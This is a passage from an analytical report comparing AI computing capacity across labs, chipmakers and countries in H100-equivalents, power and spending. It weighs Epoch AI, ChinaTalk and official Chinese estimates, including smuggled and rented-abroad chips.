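That 46% depends partly on a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, but she didn't specify a unit. If she meant half by cost, the cloud's share of H100e was probably smaller, because cloud customers favour the more expensive Nvidia chips. Cutting the cloud's share to 40% would raise DeepMind's total by about 5%, to 1.65 million H100e, so this ambiguity alone would not put DeepMind first.

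The computing power of Meta's laboratory is similarly uncertain, because Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation but needed some of them to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory gets about half, with an interval of 33% to 80%, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy". If its share were about 64%, the laboratory would overtake Anthropic.

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also follow different accounting rules. OpenAI's total probably excludes the computing power Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%. Anthropic's total includes the equivalent capacity at its cloud partners because Anthropic pays for it. Excluding that capacity would cut Anthropic's total by about 10%, to 1.07 million H100e, barely ahead of Meta's laboratory.

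### How far the power and computing rankings depend on each other

Epoch AI calculates OpenAI's H100e figure from OpenAI's power figure, so OpenAI's first place in H100e does not independently confirm its lead over Anthropic in gigawatts. Epoch starts with 1,900 MW and makes small corrections for rounding and possible misreporting, which bring the figure to 1,950 MW. It then divides each year's additions among Nvidia's chips according to Nvidia's sales, converts the megawatts into numbers of chips, and multiplies by the chips' ratings. If the 1,900 MW figure is wrong, the resulting 1.74 million H100e is wrong by about the same proportion.

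Anthropic's figure is circular in the same way, and its starting point is weaker. It comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors about a competitor, and Epoch AI treats the memo as potentially biased.

Epoch AI's interpretation of OpenAI's 1.9 GW is also circular, because it relies partly on an expectation about computing power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because facility power would imply that OpenAI had just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. If OpenAI did mean facility power, DeepMind would probably rank first.

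Spending provides a more independent check on the estimates from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of the year and divides it by rental prices to get 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the same method gives 506,000 H100e, compared with 384,000 from power. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at that date is 420,000, so OpenAI ranks ahead of DeepMind if its computing is estimated from spending, but behind if it is estimated from power. DeepMind's interval, 214,000 to 775,000, is too wide for either ranking to mean much.

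Anthropic looks smaller relative to OpenAI when measured by spending than by power. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but OpenAI's memo credits it with 74% as much power. Applying the 42% to OpenAI's spending-based total would give Anthropic only about 0.68 million H100e and put it behind Meta's laboratory. That figure is almost certainly too low. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi provided Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2s, and Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips. Its spending may have risen late in the year, and its chips were probably cheaper to rent than OpenAI's, either of which would make the spending-based figure too low. The evidence from Amazon's sites is the best support for placing Anthropic above a million H100e because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo.

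### Operating and announced gigawatts

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much larger in contracts for future capacity than in operating power. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by an AI investor, counts 26 GW of contracts for OpenAI and 6 GW for Anthropic as of July 2026. That is a ratio of 4.3 to 1, compared with 1.36 to 1 in operating power at the end of 2025.

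Much of that difference comes from what companies disclose. The count includes only deals that the companies announced in gigawatts, and Anthropic's agreements for Trainium and TPU capacity were only partly announced that way. The count omits DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, which get most of their computing power from their parent companies.

Nvidia made nearly all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but it accounts for only 10 of the 26 GW in OpenAI's contracts. Another 10 GW is for a custom Broadcom chip that had not shipped in volume by July 2026, and 6 GW is for AMD chips. Nobody can convert these commitments into H100e with much confidence, because most of the chips that will fill them are not in use yet.

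CoreWeave, which publishes both its contracted and active power, had 3.1 GW under contract at the end of 2025, 3.6 times its active power. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the company had over 4.6 GW under contract and over 1.7 GW active. In that quarter it signed contracts for more than 900 MW and switched on about 200 MW. It expects to end 2026 with over 1.85 GW active and is aiming for more than 8 GW by 2030.

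Adding a cloud firm's contracted megawatts to a developer's can count the same capacity twice. OpenAI signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave in 2025, so some of CoreWeave's future megawatts will also be OpenAI's.

Rankings of individual projects change even more when they include announced chips. The largest project in Air Street Press's list of Nvidia's newest systems is a plan by HUMAIN, a Saudi company, for up to 600,000 chips, ahead of Abilene's target of 450,000. Across the list, Air Street Press counts 1.66 million announced chips of this type but only 100,000 in operation. The operating count is too low because Air Street Press lists the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 as still being installed in July 2026, whereas Epoch AI estimates that they had been running since October 2025.

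Rented capacity can also move quickly from one developer to another. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus by September 2026, but Anthropic was renting about 280,000 of that at Colossus 1, plus some of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, from October. Without further expansion, the two deals would leave SpaceXAI with at most about 0.84 million H100e, or 60% of what its parent company owns.

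OpenAI's lead in operating power may not last either. Some forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If both reached 5.5 GW, their order in H100e would depend on which chips they had added. OpenAI would have about 6 million H100e with Blackwells, while Anthropic would have about 4.3 million if it added only Trainium2s and 6.9 million if it added only TPU v7s.

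## China's share of the world's AI chips

In Epoch AI's sales table, Chinese companies account for about 16% of the world's AI chips but only about 7% of its computing power. Export controls explain much of the difference, because most of the Nvidia chips that China could legally buy were models that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules. Counting both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad changes China's share about as much as switching units does.

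### The share in four units

Epoch AI credits mainland Chinese customers with all of Huawei's Ascend chips and all the models Nvidia made for China: the A800, H800 and H20. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. Chinese companies also bought A100s before the first US export controls took effect in October 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that they bought about 198,000.

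The rows below total the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's sales table and ChinaTalk's figures for A100s. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Chips bought by China | Chips | H100e | Total TDP | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.20M | 0.06M | 79 MW | $2.4B |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 0.24M | 0.15M | 130 MW | $4.9B |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.50M | 0.22M | 598 MW | $17.9B |
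| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.60M | 0.21M | 240 MW | $9.0B |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.65M | 0.50M | 455 MW | $13.0B |
| **China** | **3.18M** | **1.15M** | **1,502 MW** | **$47.3B** |
| **Share of world** | **16%** | **7%** | **13%** | **16%** |

The average chip China bought has 41% of the world average rated computing power, 82% of the average TDP and 97% of the average price. China's share of spending is therefore almost the same as its share of chips, but its share of computing power is less than half as large. Chinese buyers paid about $41,000 per H100e, twice what Nvidia's customers elsewhere paid.

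The H20 causes most of the gap. Excluding it from both China's total and the world's would leave China with 9% of chips, 5% of computing power, 8% of electrical power and 10% of spending. The H20 adds about seven percentage points to China's share of chips but only one to its share of computing power.

The choice of cut-off date has little effect on China's share. Counting every designer's sales only through September 2025 gives China 16.2% of chips and 6.4% of H100e. The number of A100s in China is less certain. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of A100s before the controls, or 60,000 to 120,000 of those in the table. ChinaTalk's larger number may include chips sold in 2020 and 2021, which the table leaves out. Using Epoch AI's range would lower China's share of chips by about half a percentage point and its share of computing power by less.

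### China compared with Microsoft

Microsoft owns about half as many Nvidia chips as China has AI chips of all kinds, but Microsoft's chips provide twice the computing power. The comparison uses the earlier estimate that Microsoft bought 21% of the chips Nvidia sold outside China.

| Unit | China | Microsoft's Nvidia chips | China ÷ Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.18M | 1.63M | 1.95 |
| H100e | 1.15M | 2.31M | 0.50 |
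| Total TDP | 1.50 GW | 1.39 GW | 1.08 |
| Spending | $47.3B | $45.8B | 1.03 |

China has more AI chips than Microsoft but less computing power measured in H100e, and no plausible error in the estimate of Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales would change that. Microsoft would need a 41% share to match China in number of chips, and its share would have to fall to about 10% for China to match it in computing power.

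China and Microsoft spent nearly the same amount on AI chips and would need nearly the same amount of electricity to run them, but their rated computing power differs by a factor of two. They are too close to rank by spending or electricity. Microsoft would move ahead of China on both measures if its share were two percentage points higher, or if its AMD chips were counted.

### Nvidia and Huawei inside China

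Whether Nvidia or Huawei is China's main supplier also depends on the unit.

| Unit | Nvidia, official sales | Huawei | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.93M | 1.25M | Nvidia, by 54% |
| H100e | 0.44M | 0.71M | Huawei, by 61% |
| Total TDP | 0.81 GW | 0.70 GW | Nvidia, by 16% |
| Spending | $25.3B | $22.0B | Nvidia, by 15% |

The H20 makes up 77% of Nvidia's chips in China, 74% of their electrical power and 71% of the spending on them, but only half of their computing power. Without it, Huawei would lead in every unit. For Nvidia to match Huawei in H100e, each H20 would have to count as 0.33 of an H100, more than twice its rating of 0.15. ChinaTalk argues that the H20 can outperform an H100 at inference because of its fast memory, so a unit based on memory bandwidth could well bring Nvidia level with Huawei.

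Huawei's lead in computing power is recent. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had sold China about 361,000 H100e and Huawei 180,000. Huawei draws level around the middle of 2025 in the table's quarterly figures, but the exact quarter is uncertain because Epoch AI spreads Huawei's output evenly over each year. The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. When it eased the restriction in July, China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's official sales to China were only 2,600 H100e in the third quarter, while Huawei's were about 132,000.

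Nvidia's leads in power and spending are too small to rely on. If there were only 90,000 A100s, the middle of Epoch AI's range, both leads would shrink to about a tenth. The spending order would reverse if the Ascend 910C cost more than about $25,000 instead of the assumed $20,000. Epoch AI also notes that about $500 million of H20s went to a customer outside China, and excluding them would lower Nvidia's total by another 2%.

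### Disputed Ascend figures

Huawei's lead in H100e depends on how its Ascend chips are rated and how many it made. Published ratings for the 910B imply between 0.28 and 0.40 H100e per chip. Sources differ less about the 910C. The usual figure is 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while SemiAnalysis gives 780 trillion. Huawei's total is roughly 0.66 million H100e using the lowest rating for both chips and 0.77 million using the highest, both well above Nvidia's 0.44 million.

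Epoch AI's assumption that the 910C runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit has a larger effect. If the 910C were no faster in 8-bit, Huawei's total would fall to about 0.47 million H100e and the two suppliers would be nearly level. The assumption is reasonable because the 910B does double its speed in 8-bit, but nearly half the computing power credited to the 910C, Huawei's main chip, depends on it.

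Output estimates vary more widely. The next table keeps Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's 2024 output but replaces the 2025 figures with two of the other estimates.

| Source for 2025 output | Ascends made in 2025 | Huawei's total, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 0.71M H100e |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 0.57M H100e |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | 0.31M–0.33M H100e |

Huawei still leads if we use Bernstein's numbers. If we use the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips, Nvidia would lead in every unit, even if all of those chips were 910Cs, though that figure may not cover all of Huawei's chips.

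The 2024 figure is also disputed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs that year, half the number in the sales table. By the table's figures, Huawei supplied 180,000 H100e of computing power in 2024, more than the H20's 144,000. With 200,000 fewer 910Bs, Huawei would have supplied only about 109,000 H100e, less than the H20, but it would still lead over the whole period with about 0.64 million.

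### Smaller Chinese chipmakers

Huawei has at least nine Chinese competitors with significant sales. ChinaTalk estimates their shipments from company reports and analysts' figures, and the cut-off dates vary by company.

| Maker | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
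| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |
| **Total** | **1,195,000** | **204,000** | **0.17** |

Together these companies have shipped almost as many chips as Huawei, with less than a third of the computing power. Adding them raises China's chip count by 38% and its computing power, measured in H100e, by 18%. China's share of the world's chips rises from 16% to 21%, and its share of computing power from 6.6% to 7.7%. These new shares are slightly too high, because the world total still omits small makers elsewhere and in-house chips such as Meta's.

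Kunlunxin has sold more chips than Cambricon, but Cambricon's chips provide more computing power. Even Epoch AI's lower total for Cambricon, 35,000 H100e, exceeds Kunlunxin's 26,000. Some sources also rate Cambricon's chip higher. Doubling a reported 16-bit figure of 345 trillion operations per second to estimate 8-bit performance would give 0.35 H100e per chip. Hygon and Kunlunxin are too close in H100e to rank.

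Counting the smaller Chinese makers also changes the comparison with Nvidia. Nvidia has officially sold more chips to China than Huawei has, but the Chinese makers together have sold 2.45 million, against Nvidia's 1.93 million. They also lead in computing power, with 0.91 million H100e to Nvidia's 0.44 million.

### Smuggled chips

The figures so far exclude chips that reached China in breach of export controls. Epoch AI estimates that these added 660,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

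- **Diversion:** Epoch AI lists alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, allows for false allegations and failed deliveries, and scales up for undetected cases. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted computing power, though anything from 10 to 80% is plausible. The result is 530,000 H100e.
- **Resale:** Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that bypass the open grey market. This gives 700,000 H100e.

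The listed allegations alone cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Half of that computing power comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. Another 111,000 H100e comes from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres contain. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

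Since smuggling is risky, people tend to smuggle powerful chips. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 smuggled chips provided 663,000 H100e, an average of 1.4 each. The average chip that Nvidia officially sold to China provides 0.23. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's chip count by 15% and its computing power by 58%, whereas adding the smaller Chinese makers raises the chip count more than the computing power. With the smuggled chips included, China has 19% of the world's AI chips and 10% of the H100e. These shares are close to the 18% and 10% at the start of this report, which probably also include smuggling.

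Nvidia's official sales to China outnumber smuggled chips by about four to one, but the smuggled chips have more total computing power by the median estimate, at 0.66 million H100 equivalents (H100e) compared with 0.44 million for official sales. Official sales are still larger in number at the top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips, which is 1.09 million. The ranking by computing power is much less certain, because the bottom of the interval is well below official sales in H100e.

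Including smuggled chips also raises Nvidia's total to 1.10 million H100e, compared with Huawei's 0.71 million. Even the low estimate of smuggling would make the two about level. Epoch AI's finding that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power therefore applies only to official sales.

Other estimates of smuggling are closer to Epoch AI's in number of chips than in computing power. ChinaTalk's total of 378,000 chips is 19% below Epoch AI's, but its 452,000 H100e is 32% below, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. For 2024, ChinaTalk also takes 140,000 chips from a study by CNAS, a US think tank, and counts each as an H100, although CNAS's mix included many A100s. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only about 103,000 H100e.

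CNAS (2025) estimated the share of the computing power China acquired in 2024 that came from smuggled chips. Its median estimate was 6% for inference capacity and 10% for training capacity. The inference share is lower because legally bought H20s count for more in that measure.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can legally rent chips in foreign data centres, subject to some restrictions. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1.03 million H100e this way, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 1.8 million, more than from any other source. It simulated different sizes for known projects, including those of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and allowed for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is how much capacity ByteDance uses at an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

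The next table starts with official Nvidia sales and Huawei's chips, then adds ChinaTalk's estimates one at a time. The shares use a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| What the count includes | China's H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia sales and Huawei | 1.15M | 5.7% |
| Also AMD and smaller Chinese makers | 1.37M | 6.9% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.83M | 9.1% |
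| Also chips rented abroad | 2.85M | 14% |

The first row is essentially Epoch AI's ownership estimate, which it published as "just over 5%". This is lower than the 6.6% from the sales table because its world total also includes chips that Nvidia and others sold in the last months of 2025. Epoch AI's later correction to the world total raises China's share by only about 0.3 percentage points.

ChinaTalk rounds the last row to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and describes it as about an eighth of the world's computing power, though it is closer to a seventh. China's share is 2.5 times as large in the last row as in the first, and it increases by the same factor when the sales table counts chips instead of H100e. A figure of 14 to 16% for China could therefore be either a narrow count of chips or a broad count of computing power.

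A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its AI models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two estimates were compared only after both were finished, so their agreement gives the figure some support. But with an interval this wide, the close match could be luck, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

Adding rented chips also changes what the ranking measures. ByteDance uses chips in Johor that Oracle owns, so counting them as China's means either subtracting them from Oracle's total or counting them twice. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, so their distance from the customer should matter much less than whether they are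 in the same building.

Even the broad estimate for China is below the nearly 3.5 million H100e that Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. The top of ChinaTalk's interval would put China ahead, although some of the rented chips might belong to Microsoft.

### Official Chinese totals

The Chinese government publishes its own figure for "intelligent computing power", meaning computing power for AI. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), gives 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, citing a report by the National Data Administration. According to Xinhua's account of that report, the figure counts 16-bit operations.

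An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit rate. Dividing the official total by that gives:

1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rate, as the definition of H100e might suggest, would wrongly halve the result. The conversion also assumes the government used ordinary peak ratings. Nvidia publishes a second set of ratings, twice as high, for calculations that skip zeros in the data. If the official total used those, the true figure would be lower.

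The Chinese government's figure of 1.6 million H100e is 40% more than Epoch AI's count of official Nvidia sales and Huawei chips. It is 12% less than ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.83 million for everything except rented chips. ChinaTalk's estimate is the fairer comparison if the government counted all the hardware in the country. The government's figure would give China about 8% of the world's computing power.

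Other official figures come from the industry ministry. The National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper reported 2,185 exaFLOP/s (EFLOPS, each equal to 1,000 petaFLOP/s) at the end of June 2026, again in 16-bit, up 177% from a year earlier. That growth rate implies 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, the same number as in the Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), so the ministry's older figure was probably in 16-bit too.

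The March figure below comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the latest figure comes from Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). The September 2025 figure is calculated from the 146% growth rate that Zhou and Zhao report.

| End of | Official total | H100e, assuming 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 0.80M |
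| September 2025 | 1,054 EFLOPS | 1.06M |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.61M |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.90M |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.21M |
| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.62M |

The increase in late 2025 is hard to explain with chip sales. The official total rose by about 0.54 million H100e in the last quarter, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold only 0.13 million. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2025, spread evenly over the year, would add another 0.12 million. Some of the rest may be older chips that owners had only just installed. The December figure also comes from a different agency, which may have counted more data centres than the ministry did.

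Figures from different years can use different number formats. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put China's total computing power in 2024 at 280 EFLOPS, measured in 32-bit operations and including all kinds of computing. Comparing this with the later figure of 1,590 EFLOPS would suggest almost sixfold growth in a year, but much of the difference comes from the change in format and scope.

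Gu reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing power at 725 EFLOPS in 2024 and forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025. The forecast equals 1.05 million H100e if the figures are 16-bit, which is a third below the official total and slightly below Epoch AI's narrow count. IDC and Inspur also valued the Chinese market at $19.0 billion in 2024. That is close to the $18.6 billion in the sales table for China's purchases of H20s and Ascends that year, though the IDC figure may cover more than chips.

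### H200 sales and new Chinese chips in 2026

The average AI chip in China could have improved quickly in 2026, because the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire called the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. One H200 counts as one H100e, as much as nearly seven H20s.

The US began reviewing applications for licences to export Nvidia H200 chips to China individually in January, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

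Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity for them. Two full allowances, or 200,000 chips, would need about 290 MW of IT power. A ranking by owner would count all 200,000 toward Chinese companies, but a ranking of hardware running on the mainland would leave most of them out.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why or for how long. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next quarterly forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

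At the table's price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, or fewer if the revenue includes other server parts. Compared with all the H20s sold to China, that is 6% of the chips and 13% of the cost, but 43% of the computing power. They would add 3% to China's chip count at the end of 2025 and 8% to its computing power in H100e.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, could have the opposite effect. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) describes a Huawei system in which 1,024 of these chips together perform 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. Each chip therefore equals about 0.49 H100e, compared with 0.77 for the older 910C. If Huawei had made Ascend 950s instead of the 600,000 910Cs it made in 2025, its chip count would be the same, but its total computing power would be about 170,000 H100e lower. The system runs twice as fast in 4-bit, so the new chip would compare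 better in that format.

Cambricon also aims to expand production to 500,000 chips in 2026, nearly four times its sales in the previous two years combined, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI. If they all had the same rating as its current model, these chips would add 0.13 million H100e, but up to 300,000 of them would be more advanced models, including a faster successor.

China's official total rose by about 1.0 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Licensed H200s account for at most about a tenth of that increase, since Nvidia sold few before August. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e in the third quarter alone, so China's share of the world's computing power probably fell even though its total grew by more than 60%.

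The industry ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS, reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), is almost four times the September 2026 total. If the ministry means 16-bit operations, the target equals about 9.9 million H100e, roughly twice what Google owned at the end of 2025.

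## Countries ranked by clusters, electricity and ownership

It is hard to tell from chip sales where the chips end up, because firms often build data centres abroad. Lists of known sites, lists of supercomputers and national electricity statistics all assign computing power to the country where it is located. The United States ranks first in each, but its total ranges from almost eight times China's to less than twice China's.

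### Known AI clusters

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of about 500 systems from public reports. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results. They checked each candidate by hand and added systems from existing lists. Two Chinese-language analysts also searched for sites in China and Hong Kong. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus, use AI chips and, when it opened, have at least 1% of the performance of the largest system then operating.

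In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the listed performance and China about 15%. The European Union had about 5%.

| Host | 16-bit operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 0.56 × 10²⁰ | 50,000 |

The American lead over China is 4.8 to 1 in 16-bit operations but 7.7 to 1 in H100e. Part of the difference probably comes from missing data. To calculate H100e, Pilz and colleagues take a system's rate in the lowest precision for which they have a figure and divide it by an H100's 8-bit rate. This roughly halves the result for a system with only a 16-bit figure. Many Chinese systems may have only that figure, because their owners often announce a total without naming the chips. China's 16-bit total equals about 190,000 H100s, so most of it seems to have been halved in the conversion to H100e.

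The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. It includes 20 to 37% of all H100s and H200s made by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of China's H20s. With so little coverage, one site can greatly change a country's total. xAI's Colossus, at 200,000 H100e, made up almost a quarter of the list's American total and was larger than all the known Chinese systems combined.

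Coverage may also differ between countries. Pilz and colleagues compared their list with IDC's national totals and estimated that they had found 10% of China's 16-bit performance in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The true American lead in 16-bit operations would be almost 10 to 1 if they found 20% of China's performance and 10% of America's, and 2.4 to 1 if those rates were reversed.

The sales data support the 20% figure for China. Dividing 110,000 H100e by 20% gives 550,000, and Nvidia and Huawei sold 541,000 H100e in China by the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales table. But neither number accounts for smuggled chips, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

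The American share is much smaller by number of clusters. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* counts 187 American clusters among the 746 in the dataset, or 25%. That count appears to include planned sites, and it gives a university machine with a few thousand chips the same weight as Colossus.

The dataset also has figures for power and hardware cost, but they provide little independent evidence about countries. For 85% of systems, Pilz and colleagues calculated power from the chips:

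Power = number of chips × TDP × 2.03 for other equipment × an allowance for cooling

Where owners did not report a cost, the estimate multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 for servers, 1.23 for networking and 0.85 for a bulk discount. These multipliers are the same for every country, so except where owners reported figures, a ranking by power or cost reflects only the number and mix of chips. The cost of any one system could also be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

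Epoch AI has since renamed the dataset "GPU clusters", and its *AI data centers* dates the latest version to 13 March 2026. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses a later snapshot of the data, covering 482 existing clusters, in which the United States has 77.6% of 16-bit performance and China has 10.8%, a ratio of 7.2 to 1.

The import data give the same ratio. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. These estimates use customs records and domestic production, so they don't depend on owners announcing their systems.

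Any list of sites goes out of date quickly. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it is now about eight times as large as in March 2025, when Pilz and colleagues finished their search, so most of today's AI chips did not exist then.

### Why the TOP500 is a poor guide

The TOP500 (2026) list ranks supercomputers by their measured speed on Linpack, a test that solves linear equations using 64-bit numbers. In June 2026 LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, entered in first place with 2.20 exaflop/s. El Capitan, a US government machine, fell to second with 1.81 exaflop/s. In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever.

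The June list, measured by number of systems, differs considerably from the cluster data. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counts 162 systems in the United States, 44 in Japan, 41 in Germany and 30 in China. Europe as a whole has about 154 systems, or 31% of the list, while the European Union has 5% of known AI cluster performance.

China's share of the TOP500 list is larger by measured speed than by number of systems. It has 30 of the 500 systems, or 6%. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives a total of 18.74 exaflop/s for the whole list, of which China's LineShine alone accounts for 11.7%. Even if China's other 29 systems all ran at the list's minimum speed, the country would have 12% of the total performance.

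That share depends almost entirely on one machine. In November 2025 China had 40 systems on the list, and the fastest, Sunway TaihuLight, ranked 24th, with 0.6% of the total performance, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*. Seven months later China had a quarter fewer systems on the list, but one of them ranked first.

LineShine's 64-bit speed is a poor measure of its value for AI, which mostly uses 16-bit precision or lower. On a test that allows lower precision, LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s and came fourth. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) takes this modest gain over its 64-bit speed as a sign that the machine has no chips specialised for low-precision work. At their rated 16-bit speed, 8,000 H100s would match that result. If H100s reached only half their rated speed on the test, matching LineShine would take 16,000, less than a tenth of the number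 of chips at Colossus in early 2025. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, enough to run roughly 29,000 H100s with their servers and networking.

In another example from Pilz and colleagues, Microsoft's Eagle is only 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on Linpack, but its rated 8-bit speed is almost seven times as high because Fugaku has no GPUs. Counting Linpack operations therefore favours countries whose supercomputers were built for science.

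The list also leaves out most of the largest AI systems, because owners choose whether to submit them. Running the test takes machines and engineers away from paying work, and companies may not want competitors to know what they have. Companies own about 80% of the AI computing power in the data from Pilz and colleagues. Colossus's 200,000 chips would have scored about 7.7 exaflop/s in early 2025 at Eagle's measured speed per H100, three and a half times LineShine's score.

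US sanctions on several Chinese supercomputer companies and national centres between 2019 and 2021 gave Chinese owners a further reason not to submit their systems, and China stopped submitting new ones in 2022. LineShine is the first new Chinese entry since then, but it doesn't show how much other capacity China has. The fall from 40 Chinese systems to 30 is therefore not evidence that China's AI computing power has shrunk.

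### Data-centre electricity

The gap between countries is much narrower when measured by data-centre electricity use. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. The United States accounted for 45% of this, China 25% and Europe 15%. The United States therefore leads China by 1.8 to 1 in data-centre electricity use, compared with about 7 to 1 in AI chips measured in H100e.

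Most of that electricity was not used for AI. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, which implies about 3.3 million in the middle of 2024 at Emberson's growth rate. If each H100e needed as much power as an H100, including cooling, and ran at 70% of capacity, they would have used about 39 terawatt-hours in a year, or 9% of the total. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because older chips need more power per H100e and some chips had not yet been installed, but other computing would still have used most of the electricity.

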